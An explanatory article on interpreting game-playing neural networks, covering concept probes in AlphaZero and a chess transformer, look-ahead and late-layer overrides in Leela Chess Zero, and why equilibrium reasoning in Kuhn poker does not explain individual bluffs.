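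It is also unclear what the grandmasters lacked at the start. A player who misses the queen's retreat to c1 may never have considered it, or may not have calculated far enough to see that it works. AlphaZero's search examines many more positions than a person can. Schut and colleagues favour the explanation that human players learn habits about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero has no such habits to overcome. In the preprint, they add that AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions assuming best play by both sides, while people may have other aims when they play.

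### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

If AlphaZero's deeper layers contain concepts that people lack, they might also contain fewer of the ones people have. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports such a pattern in a different network. That network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and it reaches grandmaster level without search. Unlike AlphaZero, which taught itself, it was trained for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* on positions that Stockfish had already evaluated.

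Lomasov and colleagues tested six strategic concepts using a published collection of 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by theme. One of their probes adapts the vector method of Schut and colleagues. Its accuracy on well-defined concepts was about 80 to 85 percent in layers 2 to 5, but had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. Guessing would give 50 percent if positions with and without the concept were equally common.

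They conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. But comparing layers 2 and 15 doesn't show that stronger players use fewer human concepts, because both layers are stages of one calculation in the same player. A comparison across training would be better evidence. McGrath and colleagues found that, in one case, AlphaZero's activations became better predictors of Stockfish's score for threats as AlphaZero grew stronger, but later became worse ones. Many other concepts in AlphaZero's network remained readable through the later layers.

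Another result suggests that the low scores may not mean the information is missing. The vector method reads the activations at a single point in the transformer's input sequence. A more complex probe reads the whole sequence, including that point, but it scored lower on every concept, between 57 and 67 percent on standard chess. This probe had at least as much information as the vector method and failed to extract it, perhaps because it had too few examples to learn from. The same could be true of the simpler probes in layer 15.

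### The test on Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues also wanted to know whether the network had learned general concepts or only familiar arrangements of pieces. They turned to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The researchers then trained probes on standard chess and tested them on these positions. The vector method gave the following accuracies:

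| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts (advanced squares safe from enemy pawns) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

The paper's summary gives the drop in accuracy as 10 to 20 percent, but its detailed results show smaller drops. Across the three kinds of probe, accuracy fell by about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, or 2 to 15 percent of its original value.

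Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. It could equally come from the probes, which were trained only on standard chess and may have learned features that correlate with a concept there. Probes trained only on Chess960 also scored below the standard-chess results, but they had at most 240 positions to learn from. The network's playing strength is stronger evidence of a weakness. It plays at a rating of about 2,750 in standard chess but, according to Lomasov and colleagues, much closer to amateur level in Chess960. This shows that its skill transfers badly, but not which concepts are responsible.

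### Why a concept in the network may not be the reason for a move

A successful probe with good baselines shows that training made a concept, or something closely correlated with it, easy to extract from a layer. McGrath and colleagues point out that the probe can't distinguish the two. Editing the board often can't either, because one edit can change two concepts at once. For example, if a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

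A concept passes a harder test if another network, the student, can learn it, because its prototypes must then share something that helps a player choose good moves. The prototypes for an accidental direction in the activations would not. But the student's improvement does not show how AlphaZero found those moves. Suppose all the prototypes for one vector reward a quiet queen move. A student that learns to try quiet queen moves will do better on them, even if AlphaZero found the move in one position because its network rated the move highly from the start, and in another because the search found a flaw in the attack. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that there may be many conceptual explanations for AlphaZero's preference. They write that the mathematical reason is that the preferred line has the highest estimated value at each move.

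A good chess reason for a move may not explain why AlphaZero prefers it. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move: bringing out a knight to f6, known as the Berlin defence, or advancing a pawn to a6. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random starting point. Two of the networks gave the knight move probabilities of 92.8 and 88.9 percent, and the other two gave the pawn move 89.2 and 85.8 percent. In theory the two moves are about equally good. The strengths of the Berlin defence are the same for all four networks, so they can't explain why only two of them prefer it.

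To show that a concept led to a particular move, researchers have to intervene inside the network. In the position with the queen's retreat to c1, they could remove the concept's vector from the activations and check whether the retreat becomes less probable while unrelated moves keep their probabilities. The preprint by Schut and colleagues includes a test that amplifies concept vectors, but this does not show whether the network relies on them in ordinary play. McGrath and colleagues warn that all such edits, including removing a vector, may create activations unlike any that occur in real play, and that later layers may then produce nonsense. Later researchers ran causal tests on Leela Chess Zero to find out whether its choice of move depends on information about future moves.

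## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead inside the network, and when it is overruled

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. Programmers designed the search to look ahead, but it is harder to tell whether the network also does so on its own. The network turns a position into move probabilities in a single pass. It might do this by applying many rules of thumb, such as favoring knight forks, without representing any later move.

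Three studies looked for an answer inside the network. Except in one set of experiments, they ran the network without search, so their findings concern the network's own move preferences, not the moves the full engine plays.

### One token for each square

Leela's network is a transformer, which processes its input as units called tokens. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, whereas a language model's are words or parts of words. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, which 15 successive layers update. In every layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. Each head computes a 64-by-64 grid of weights that set how much one square receives from another. A feed-forward step then processes each square's list separately.

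Like AlphaZero's network, Leela's has a policy output and a value output, but its value output gives separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. It has about 100 million parameters, learned from games that an earlier Leela network played with search.

A move's score depends directly on only two of the final lists, those for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed from this that the network might also keep information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. They could therefore intervene on the activations for one square in one layer and leave the other 63 squares unchanged.

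### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles on the chess website Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. They count every turn by either player as a move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In their example, White's knight goes to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

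A puzzle had to pass three filters:

- A much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 adjustable numbers, gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 percent.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50 percent.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent.

The first filter removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The second removes puzzles the network fails, because it may not represent the correct line at all in those. The third keeps only puzzles where the opponent's reply is fairly obvious, because nobody could predict the third move if it depended on an open choice. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

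### Patching the square of a future move

Activation patching needs a second, altered position. Jenner and colleagues made candidate positions by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece. They kept alterations that cut the full network's probability for the correct move to below 10 percent but barely affected the weak network's. These alterations matter for reasons the weak network does not detect, so they are more likely to involve look-ahead.

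They then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move. For a move with probability p, the log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Patching the third move's target square, where the piece lands, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The researchers compared this with the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target, where they expected large effects anyway. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to about 37 percent. The comparison is demanding because one square chosen in advance is measured against whichever of 61 others had the largest effect.

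The square with the largest effect also changes from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle, it is the altered square, h6, in an early layer, then the rook's future square, h4, and finally the knight's square, g6. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order, as expected if information about the third move reaches the first move's square in time to affect the choice.

### A single attention weight

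When the researchers patched attention heads instead of squares, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out. Its largest attention weight often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A fall of 1.5 reduces a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence that information moves through the network by a specific route, though cutting that route did less damage in most puzzles, perhaps because the information can also take other routes.

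Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the network could use the rook heads to compute what the rook would attack from there. Using only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of that move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

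### Reading the third move with a probe

The last of their tests was a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it estimates the probability that the third move lands on square y:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations for square y in the layer under study, and the matrices U and V and the constant c are learned. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece comes from.

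The probe for the target square reached 92 percent accuracy after layer 12 on puzzles it had not trained on. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a network with random weights, a baseline the AlphaZero study also used. The patching and ablation tests had already shown that the network uses information stored on the future move's square.

### What the selection leaves open

The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5 percent of the original 900,000. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network uses look-ahead in some positions, and their evidence supports that. The evidence can't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play, where many positions need no calculation.

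The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. In the other 17 percent of the selected puzzles, most effects are in the same direction but weaker. The result for L12H12 reverses in these puzzles, with the other 4,095 weights together mattering more than the single one.

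The study kept only puzzles that the network solves, so the network's look-ahead and final move agreed in every position. The tests could therefore show that look-ahead contributes to good moves, but not what the network plays when something else in it favours a different move.

### Five and seven moves ahead, and a second line

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz analyzes the puzzles by type. He labels each puzzle by numbering the squares its moves land on, in the order they first appear. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares.

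Attention head L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles, mainly those that end in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, seems to do similar work in longer puzzles and responds more when there is no mate. In 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect when patched. "Look-ahead" may therefore be several mechanisms, each suited to a kind of position.

The fifth move's target square also affects the choice of the first move, but how much depends on the puzzle type. The effect is strong in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent twice captures on the square the solver has just moved to. It is barely visible in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just reached. L12H12 responds to the same patterns whether they occur at moves one to three or later in the line, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths.

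Cruz had about 2,200 puzzles for testing the seventh move, the solver's fourth turn. Probe accuracy was low but better than on a random network, and he thinks this move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes could also predict the opponent's second and fourth moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the solver's moves. Jenner and colleagues found the same for the second move and suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

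Cruz then looked at 609 positions in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Jenner and colleagues studied a single line, whereas this result shows that information about both continuations affects the choice. It doesn't establish that the network follows each line to its end and compares the results, as an ordinary search would.

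The results also don't settle whether the network is calculating. A strong player may know the knight sacrifice on g6 followed by rook to h4 as a stock pattern and play it without calculating. A network that had learned thousands of such patterns might also store important information on h4. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The results support "look-ahead" in the modest sense that the network represents later moves of the correct line and those representations influence its first move.

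### Reading a move from every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the positions that the earlier selection had excluded. They adapted the logit lens, which shows what move the network would prefer if its calculation stopped early. They read layer 8, for example, by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeping the rescaling steps in between, and passing the result to the policy output. The layers run from 0 to 14, so the reading after layer 14 is the network's actual output.

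The researchers tested the readings by having them play one another. The reading taken before the first layer had an Elo rating of 351. The rating reached 993 after layer 5 and rose slowly to 1,117 by layer 11, then quickly to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the output. Until about layer 12, the readings rank the moves in an order almost unrelated to the final one. The last few layers therefore do much more than sharpen a choice made earlier.

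Readings from earlier layers need some care, because the policy output was trained to read only the last layer and no earlier layer chooses a move. In one puzzle that the network solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White's pawn captures it, and Black's rook mates on h6. After layer 12, the lens gives the rook move to h6 52 percent and the knight sacrifice 28 percent. Sandmann and colleagues interpret this as a preference for bringing the rook into play. But the rook move is also the third move of the solution, so the lens may be picking up a future move and showing it as a candidate for the current one.

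### Solved midway, lost at the output

The network solved 88.6 percent of 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles. In some of the puzzles it failed, which Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten puzzles", the reading from an earlier layer was correct but the final output was not. Their figures imply roughly 450 of these, or about two-fifths of the network's failures.

To get a larger set for testing look-ahead, they applied the filters of Jenner and colleagues but kept puzzles that an earlier layer solved and the output did not. They also required the network to assign more than 50 percent probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, to ensure it could follow the winning line. This produced 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

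Of the puzzles where these losses occur, 87.3 percent have a winning line that involves a sacrifice, and almost half have one that ends in checkmate. The correct first move is usually a check, a capture or both, but in 68.3 percent of the puzzles the network instead preferred a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check.

### One mate in two, layer by layer

In one of these puzzles, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. The readings for five of Black's moves develop as follows:

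| Read after | Queen takes f1 (correct) | Queen takes h2 | Queen takes g3 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
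| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The correct move has the highest probability from layer 0 onward, but this is not evidence of look-ahead. After layer 0, four captures by the queen together have 98 percent of the probability, and three of them lose. The early layers seem to give high probability to captures in general, and one of these captures happens to be correct.

At layer 12, the correct capture's probability rises to 88 percent while the other captures almost vanish, so the reading now separates the winning capture from the losing ones. Layer 12 also contains the head L12H12. Setting that head's single look-ahead weight to zero in this puzzle cuts the correct move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, which shows that the information still has some effect on the output.

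The last two layers then reverse the order, and the network's final top choice is to bring the queen back to c8, which loses. When the network evaluates the resulting positions, its value output gives Black a 99.8 percent chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 98.9 percent chance of losing after the retreat.

### Did the look-ahead fail?

Sandmann and colleagues ran the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the 8,648 puzzles to find out whether the network misses them because its look-ahead breaks down. The network still gives the correct move some probability in its output, so a patch or an ablation can lower that probability.

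The results resemble those for solved puzzles, but the effects are somewhat smaller. Patching the third move's target square again had unusually large effects in the middle and later layers. In 85.9 percent of the puzzles suitable for this test, the effect was larger than 95 percent of the effects of patching a random square. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

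So look-ahead was usually present, but the early captures in the mate puzzle show that its presence doesn't establish that it produced the correct reading in the middle of the network. The researchers tested whether it did on 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still led after layer 13. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 took the correct move out of the lead in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 5.8 percent for cutting the strongest other weight in the same head. Cutting both the original L12H12 weight and the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4 percent.

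They treat these percentages as lower bounds, since the information may take other routes. That is reasonable, but there may still be many puzzles in which simpler preferences, such as the preference for captures, would have ranked the correct move first without look-ahead. There is good evidence that the network computed a solution by look-ahead and then discarded it in a substantial share of the puzzles, but it is less certain that it did so in all 8,648.

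The value output is further evidence that the network can identify the right move. In 97.0 percent of the puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's own choice. This comparison requires running the network twice more, once after each move. At the puzzle position itself, the value output doesn't favour a win either, averaging 21.6 percent for a win, 42.1 percent for a draw and 36.3 percent for a loss. The chance of a win rises to 75.6 percent only after the correct move. The network's move choice and its value output therefore don't contradict each other about the same position. The result shows that the position is easier to judge after the correct move than before it.

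### Cautious chess

Because the replacements are so often quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play, such as sheltering the king, answering threats and holding on to pieces.

They measured caution with the Stockfish 8 scores that served as concepts in the AlphaZero study. If c(s) is one such score in position s, and s′ is the position after move m, then the preference of layer ℓ for that concept is

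$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s') - c(s)\big]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of the move in that layer's reading. The sum gives the average change in the score if one picked moves according to the reading. Over 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers leaned towards moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

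This is a correlation, so the researchers then steered the network. For each concept, they calculated which direction in a layer's activations would increase the final policy's preference for it, then added or subtracted that direction on all 64 squares. The most effective intervention, made after layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. This raised the share of the 10,000 ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Steering with random directions did much worse.

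With the same setting, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were also among the 10,000. The researchers take this as causal evidence that caution overrides the solutions.

A rival explanation is that steering makes the network favor forceful moves, which puzzles reward. In 98.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering was not restoring an earlier solution in those cases. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the safety concepts are merely labels for forceful moves. Concepts that tracked move types more closely did tend to steer somewhat better, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicted.

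Steering early in the network offers better evidence for an override. Making the network more aggressive at layer 2 hardly changed the readings in the intermediate layers for the puzzles that the steering recovered. About three quarters of the improvement in the correct move's log odds appeared in the last layer. The steering seems to have weakened whatever the last layer does to these moves, without producing a better solution in the earlier layers.

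### Would training have asked for the right move?

As in AlphaZero, the policy output is trained to match the search's visit counts, not to solve puzzles. If the search also preferred the quiet moves, the network would be doing what it was trained to do, and calling its choice a failure would be misleading.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from each puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the training target would have favoured the correct move, but the researchers think the positions most likely never came up.

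The last layer usually helps. In 77.5 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3 percent of the solved ones, the reading after layer 13 was closer to the search's preferences than the output was. This fits the idea that the network has learned a cautious habit that helps in most positions and carries over to rare ones where it loses.

The full engine also corrects most of these mistakes. When its search is limited to one position, it plays the network's top move and gets none of the forgotten puzzles right. It finds the correct first move in 53.7 percent of them when it can search 8 positions, and in 99.1 percent when it can search 2,048.

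### Why a real mechanism may not decide the move

The tests for look-ahead measure how much it contributes to the correct move, but the network's choice of move depends on everything that contributes. Suppose the correct move is a sacrifice and the only alternative is a quiet move. Look-ahead adds 2 to the sacrifice's score, and caution adds 1 to the quiet move's score in one position and 4 in another. If nothing else affects the scores, the network plays the sacrifice in the first position and the quiet move in the second, even though look-ahead contributes the same amount in both.

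| | Mild caution | Strong caution |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the sacrifice | 2 | 2 |
| Score of the quiet move | 1 | 4 |
| Probability of the sacrifice | 73% | 12% |
| Probability with look-ahead removed | 27% | 2% |
| Fall in log odds | 2 | 2 |

Removing look-ahead changes the log odds by the same amount in both positions, so a researcher would correctly conclude that the mechanism is active in both. But the network plays the sacrifice only in the first. To predict its move, the researcher would also need to know how strong the caution is. A study restricted to puzzles the network solves would include only positions like the first.

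"It saw the mate" can thus accurately describe one part of the computation without explaining the move. In the real network, the other part is much less understood. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network was still solving 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles after the last layer's attention step, so most of the reversals happen in the final feed-forward step. They don't describe how that step works, and they acknowledge that Stockfish's scores are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents. The scores are also based on positions just one move ahead, so they may not reflect the longer-term reasons for a quiet move.

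Several other Leela networks also lose correct solutions, so the loss is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the causal tests cover only one network, and the name "caution" rests largely on how steering affects that network. A more direct test would be to find and remove the parts of the final feed-forward step that lower the scores of sacrifices. If the explanation is right, the network should recover the lost solutions and start making unsound sacrifices in ordinary games.

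## Kuhn poker: explaining an equilibrium rather than a player

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a player who always bets strong cards and checks weak ones gives the cards away. Good poker strategies therefore choose some actions at random, unlike in chess, where both players see the whole board and a strong player can answer the same position with the same move every time. This randomness makes it harder to explain why a poker player took a particular action. Kuhn poker is a version of poker small enough to solve exactly, so we can see what an equilibrium does and doesn't explain about a bet.

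### The rules and the decisions that matter

Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), reduced poker to two players and three cards: a jack, a queen and a king, from lowest to highest. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 then checks, which costs nothing, or bets one more chip. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the chip already in the pot. The hand can go in five ways:

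| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Check | | Higher card wins 1 |
| Check | Bet | Fold | Player 2 wins 1 |
| Check | Bet | Call | Higher card wins 2 |
| Bet | Fold | | Player 1 wins 1 |
| Bet | Call | | Higher card wins 2 |

An information set is the set of all game states that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. If player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets, player 1 could have the jack or the king. Both states belong to one information set, so player 2 must call with the same probability in both. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, count 12 information sets in Kuhn poker, one for each combination of the three cards and the four betting histories after which a player must act.

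Many of the decisions are easy. Nobody should call with the jack, which always loses a showdown, or fold the king, which always wins one. Player 1 should not bet the queen, because a sensible opponent will fold the jack and call with the king. Player 2 gains nothing by betting the queen after a check, for the same reason. That leaves five probabilities. Player 1 must decide how often to bet the jack, bet the king, and call with the queen after checking. Player 2 must decide how often to call a bet with the queen and bet the jack after a check. Betting the jack is a bluff, since it can win only if the opponent folds.

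### Two indifference conditions

Suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets. Before the bet, the jack and the king were equally likely. If player 1 bets the jack with probability $b_J$ and the king with probability $b_K$, the chance that the bet is a bluff is $b_J/(b_J+b_K)$. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding always loses 1. The two choices are equally good when

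$$\frac{2b_J - 2b_K}{b_J+b_K} = -1 .$$

Multiplying out gives $2b_J - 2b_K = -b_J - b_K$, and so

$$b_K = 3b_J .$$

Player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding with the queen when player 1 bets the king three times as often as the jack. If player 1 bluffs more often than that, player 2 should always call with the queen, and if less often, always fold it.

The other condition concerns player 1's jack. Checking it loses 1 chip whatever happens next, because player 1 either loses the showdown or folds to a bet. If player 1 bets instead, player 2 is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. The king always calls, which costs player 1 2 chips. Let $c$ be the probability that player 2 calls with the queen. The average payoff from the bluff is then

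$$\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12\big[-2c + (1-c)\big] = -\tfrac12 - \tfrac32 c .$$

Setting this equal to −1 gives $c = 1/3$. If player 2 calls with the queen one third of the time, player 1 loses 1 chip on average with the jack, whether bluffing or checking.

### Why did it bluff?

When a program plays an equilibrium strategy as player 1 in Kuhn poker against an opponent who does the same, betting and checking with a jack both have an expected payoff of −1. If the program bets, the bluff can't be explained by saying it was worth more than checking. The program's own payoff also doesn't explain why it bluffs with one frequency rather than another.

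The frequency comes from the first condition, which contains only player 2's payoffs. Player 1 bets the jack a third as often as the king because any other ratio would give player 2 a clear best choice with the queen. The following figures are for a player 1 who always bets the king, calls with the queen two thirds of the time after checking, and varies only how often to bet the jack:

| Player 1 bets the jack | Average against an equilibrium opponent | Average against a best response |
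|---|---|---|
| Never | −1/18 | −2/18 |
| One third of the time | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Always | −1/18 | −5/18 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy. In Kuhn poker, the best response folds the queen to a player who never bluffs and calls with it against one who always does. When both sides play an equilibrium, player 1 averages −1/18 of a chip per hand, which is called the value of the game. Exploitability is how much more a best response wins than the opponent would average at equilibrium. It is 1/18 for a player 1 who never bluffs, 4/18 for one who always does, and zero for one who bluffs a third of the time. Exploitability measures the worst case, which few ordinary opponents will produce. Even Go programs that beat the best human players have turned out to be exploitable.

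The last column does give a kind of reason based on player 1's own payoff, since bluffing one third of the time gives the highest guaranteed payoff. But that reason applies to the whole strategy, not to the bet on this hand. It also depends on player 2, because the guaranteed payoff is highest at the bluffing rate that makes calling and folding equally good for player 2 with the queen.

A change to the rules shows how little the bluffer's payoff has to do with it. Suppose the casino pays player 1 an extra half chip whenever a bet with the jack makes player 2 fold. One might expect more bluffing. But player 2's payoffs have not changed, so player 1 must still bet the king three times as often as the jack to keep player 2 indifferent. What changes is player 2's calling rate with the queen, which has to rise from 1/3 to 3/7 to make the jack indifferent again. (The game is no longer zero-sum,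 since the casino adds money, but the strategies still form an equilibrium, with player 1 always betting the king.)

Against an opponent who is not playing an equilibrium, a bluff can have an ordinary reason. If player 2 calls with the queen only one fifth of the time, bluffing loses 0.8 on average, while checking still loses 1. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to look for such weaknesses by reading a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 big blinds (a standard unit of stake) per hand from the weak opponents used in its training, compared with about 0.03 for a baseline trained only against past versions of itself. Across their tests, the program won roughly twice as much with the record as when the researchers hid it. The explanation "it bluffed because the opponent folds too often" could be true of this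 program's policy, but it would be false of a program that plays a fixed equilibrium strategy, even if the opponent did fold too often.

### A family of equilibria

The first condition fixes the ratio between bluffs and bets with the king but says nothing about how often to bet the king. Kuhn showed that any frequency from zero to one will do, provided that player 1's other choices match it:

| Player 1's choice | One end of the family | Other end |
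|---|---|---|
| Bet the jack | Never | 1/3 of the time |
| Bet the king | Never | Always |
| Call with the queen after checking | 1/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time |
| Average result | −1/18 | −1/18 |

In between, $b_J = b_K/3$, and player 1 calls with the queen at a rate of $(1+b_K)/3$. This calling rate makes player 2, holding the jack, indifferent between bluffing and checking after player 1 checks. The more often player 1 bets the king, the less often player 1 holds it after checking, so player 1 has to call more often with the queen to keep bluffs from being profitable. Player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to bluff with the jack one third of the time after a check and call with the queen one third of the time after a bet.

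The value is easy to confirm from player 2's strategy. With the king, player 1 can bet. Player 2 then folds the jack, for a gain of 1, or calls with the queen a third of the time, for an average gain of 4/3. The mean of the two is 7/6. Player 1 can also check the king. Player 2 then bluffs with the jack a third of the time, for an average gain of 4/3, or checks the queen, for a gain of 1. That is 7/6 again. The jack loses 1 either way. The queen loses 1/3 on average, and player 2's bluffing rate makes calling and folding with it equally good. The average over the three cards is

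$$\tfrac13\left(-1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac76\right) = -\tfrac1{18} .$$

So player 1's payoff doesn't explain why the program checked the king, just as it doesn't explain why it bluffed. Against this opponent, checking and betting the king are both worth 7/6. A commentator could explain the check as setting a trap, but could also have explained a bet as building the pot.

The tie between betting and checking the king also depends on the stakes. Betting the king gains an extra bet when player 2 calls with the queen, and checking gains one when player 2 bluffs with the jack. These happen equally often only because the bet equals the ante, the chip each player puts in at the start. Kuhn found that with a smaller bet, player 1 always bets the king, and there is only one equilibrium strategy for player 1 instead of a family. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice the ante, player 1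 always checks the king and never bluffs.

### Mixing strategies from different equilibria

With many equilibria, it might matter whether the two players have the same one in mind. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it doesn't. Let $u$ be player 1's average payoff, and let $(s_1,s_2)$ and $(t_1,t_2)$ be two equilibria. Then

$$u(s_1,s_2) \;\ge\; u(t_1,s_2) \;\ge\; u(t_1,t_2).$$

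The first inequality holds because player 1 can't gain by leaving the first equilibrium. The second holds because player 2, who wants $u$ to be small, can't gain by leaving the second. Swapping the roles of the two equilibria gives

$$u(t_1,t_2) \;\ge\; u(s_1,t_2) \;\ge\; u(s_1,s_2),$$

so all four payoffs are equal. It follows that the mixed pair $(t_1,s_2)$ is an equilibrium too. Player 1 can't do better against $s_2$ than $u(s_1,s_2)$, which $t_1$ already earns, and the same argument applies to player 2. Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable, and one can call player 1's strategy an equilibrium strategy without saying which equilibrium player 2 is following.

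Other games lack this property. In Neller and Lanctot's version of the Battle of the Sexes, Monica prefers a movie and Gary a football game, but both would rather go together than apart. Going to the movie together gives Monica 2 and Gary 1, going to the game together gives Monica 1 and Gary 2, and going separately gives each of them 0. Both joint outings are equilibria, but if Monica plays her part of the movie equilibrium and Gary plays his part of the football one, they go separately and each gets 0. The explanation "She went to the movie because that is her part of an equilibrium" is then correct, but it justifies her choice only if she had reason to expect Gary to play his part of the same equilibrium.

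Even in Kuhn poker, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a player a fixed result once there are three players. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of equilibria in which one player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without leaving the family.

### Trying to choose among equilibria

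Game theorists have proposed extra conditions, called refinements, to rule out some equilibria. Many are based on the idea that players occasionally make mistakes. For example, a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is found by requiring players to take every action with at least some tiny probability, then taking the limit of the resulting equilibria as those minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

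Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, argues that such conditions consider too many mistakes. In his view, a player who has seen an opponent do something irrational should allow for that mistake but otherwise assume rational play. His example is a betting game in which player 1 has a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and knows which. Each player puts in half a chip, and then player 1 bets 0, 1 or 2 chips. Player 2, who doesn't know which hand player 1 has, calls or folds.

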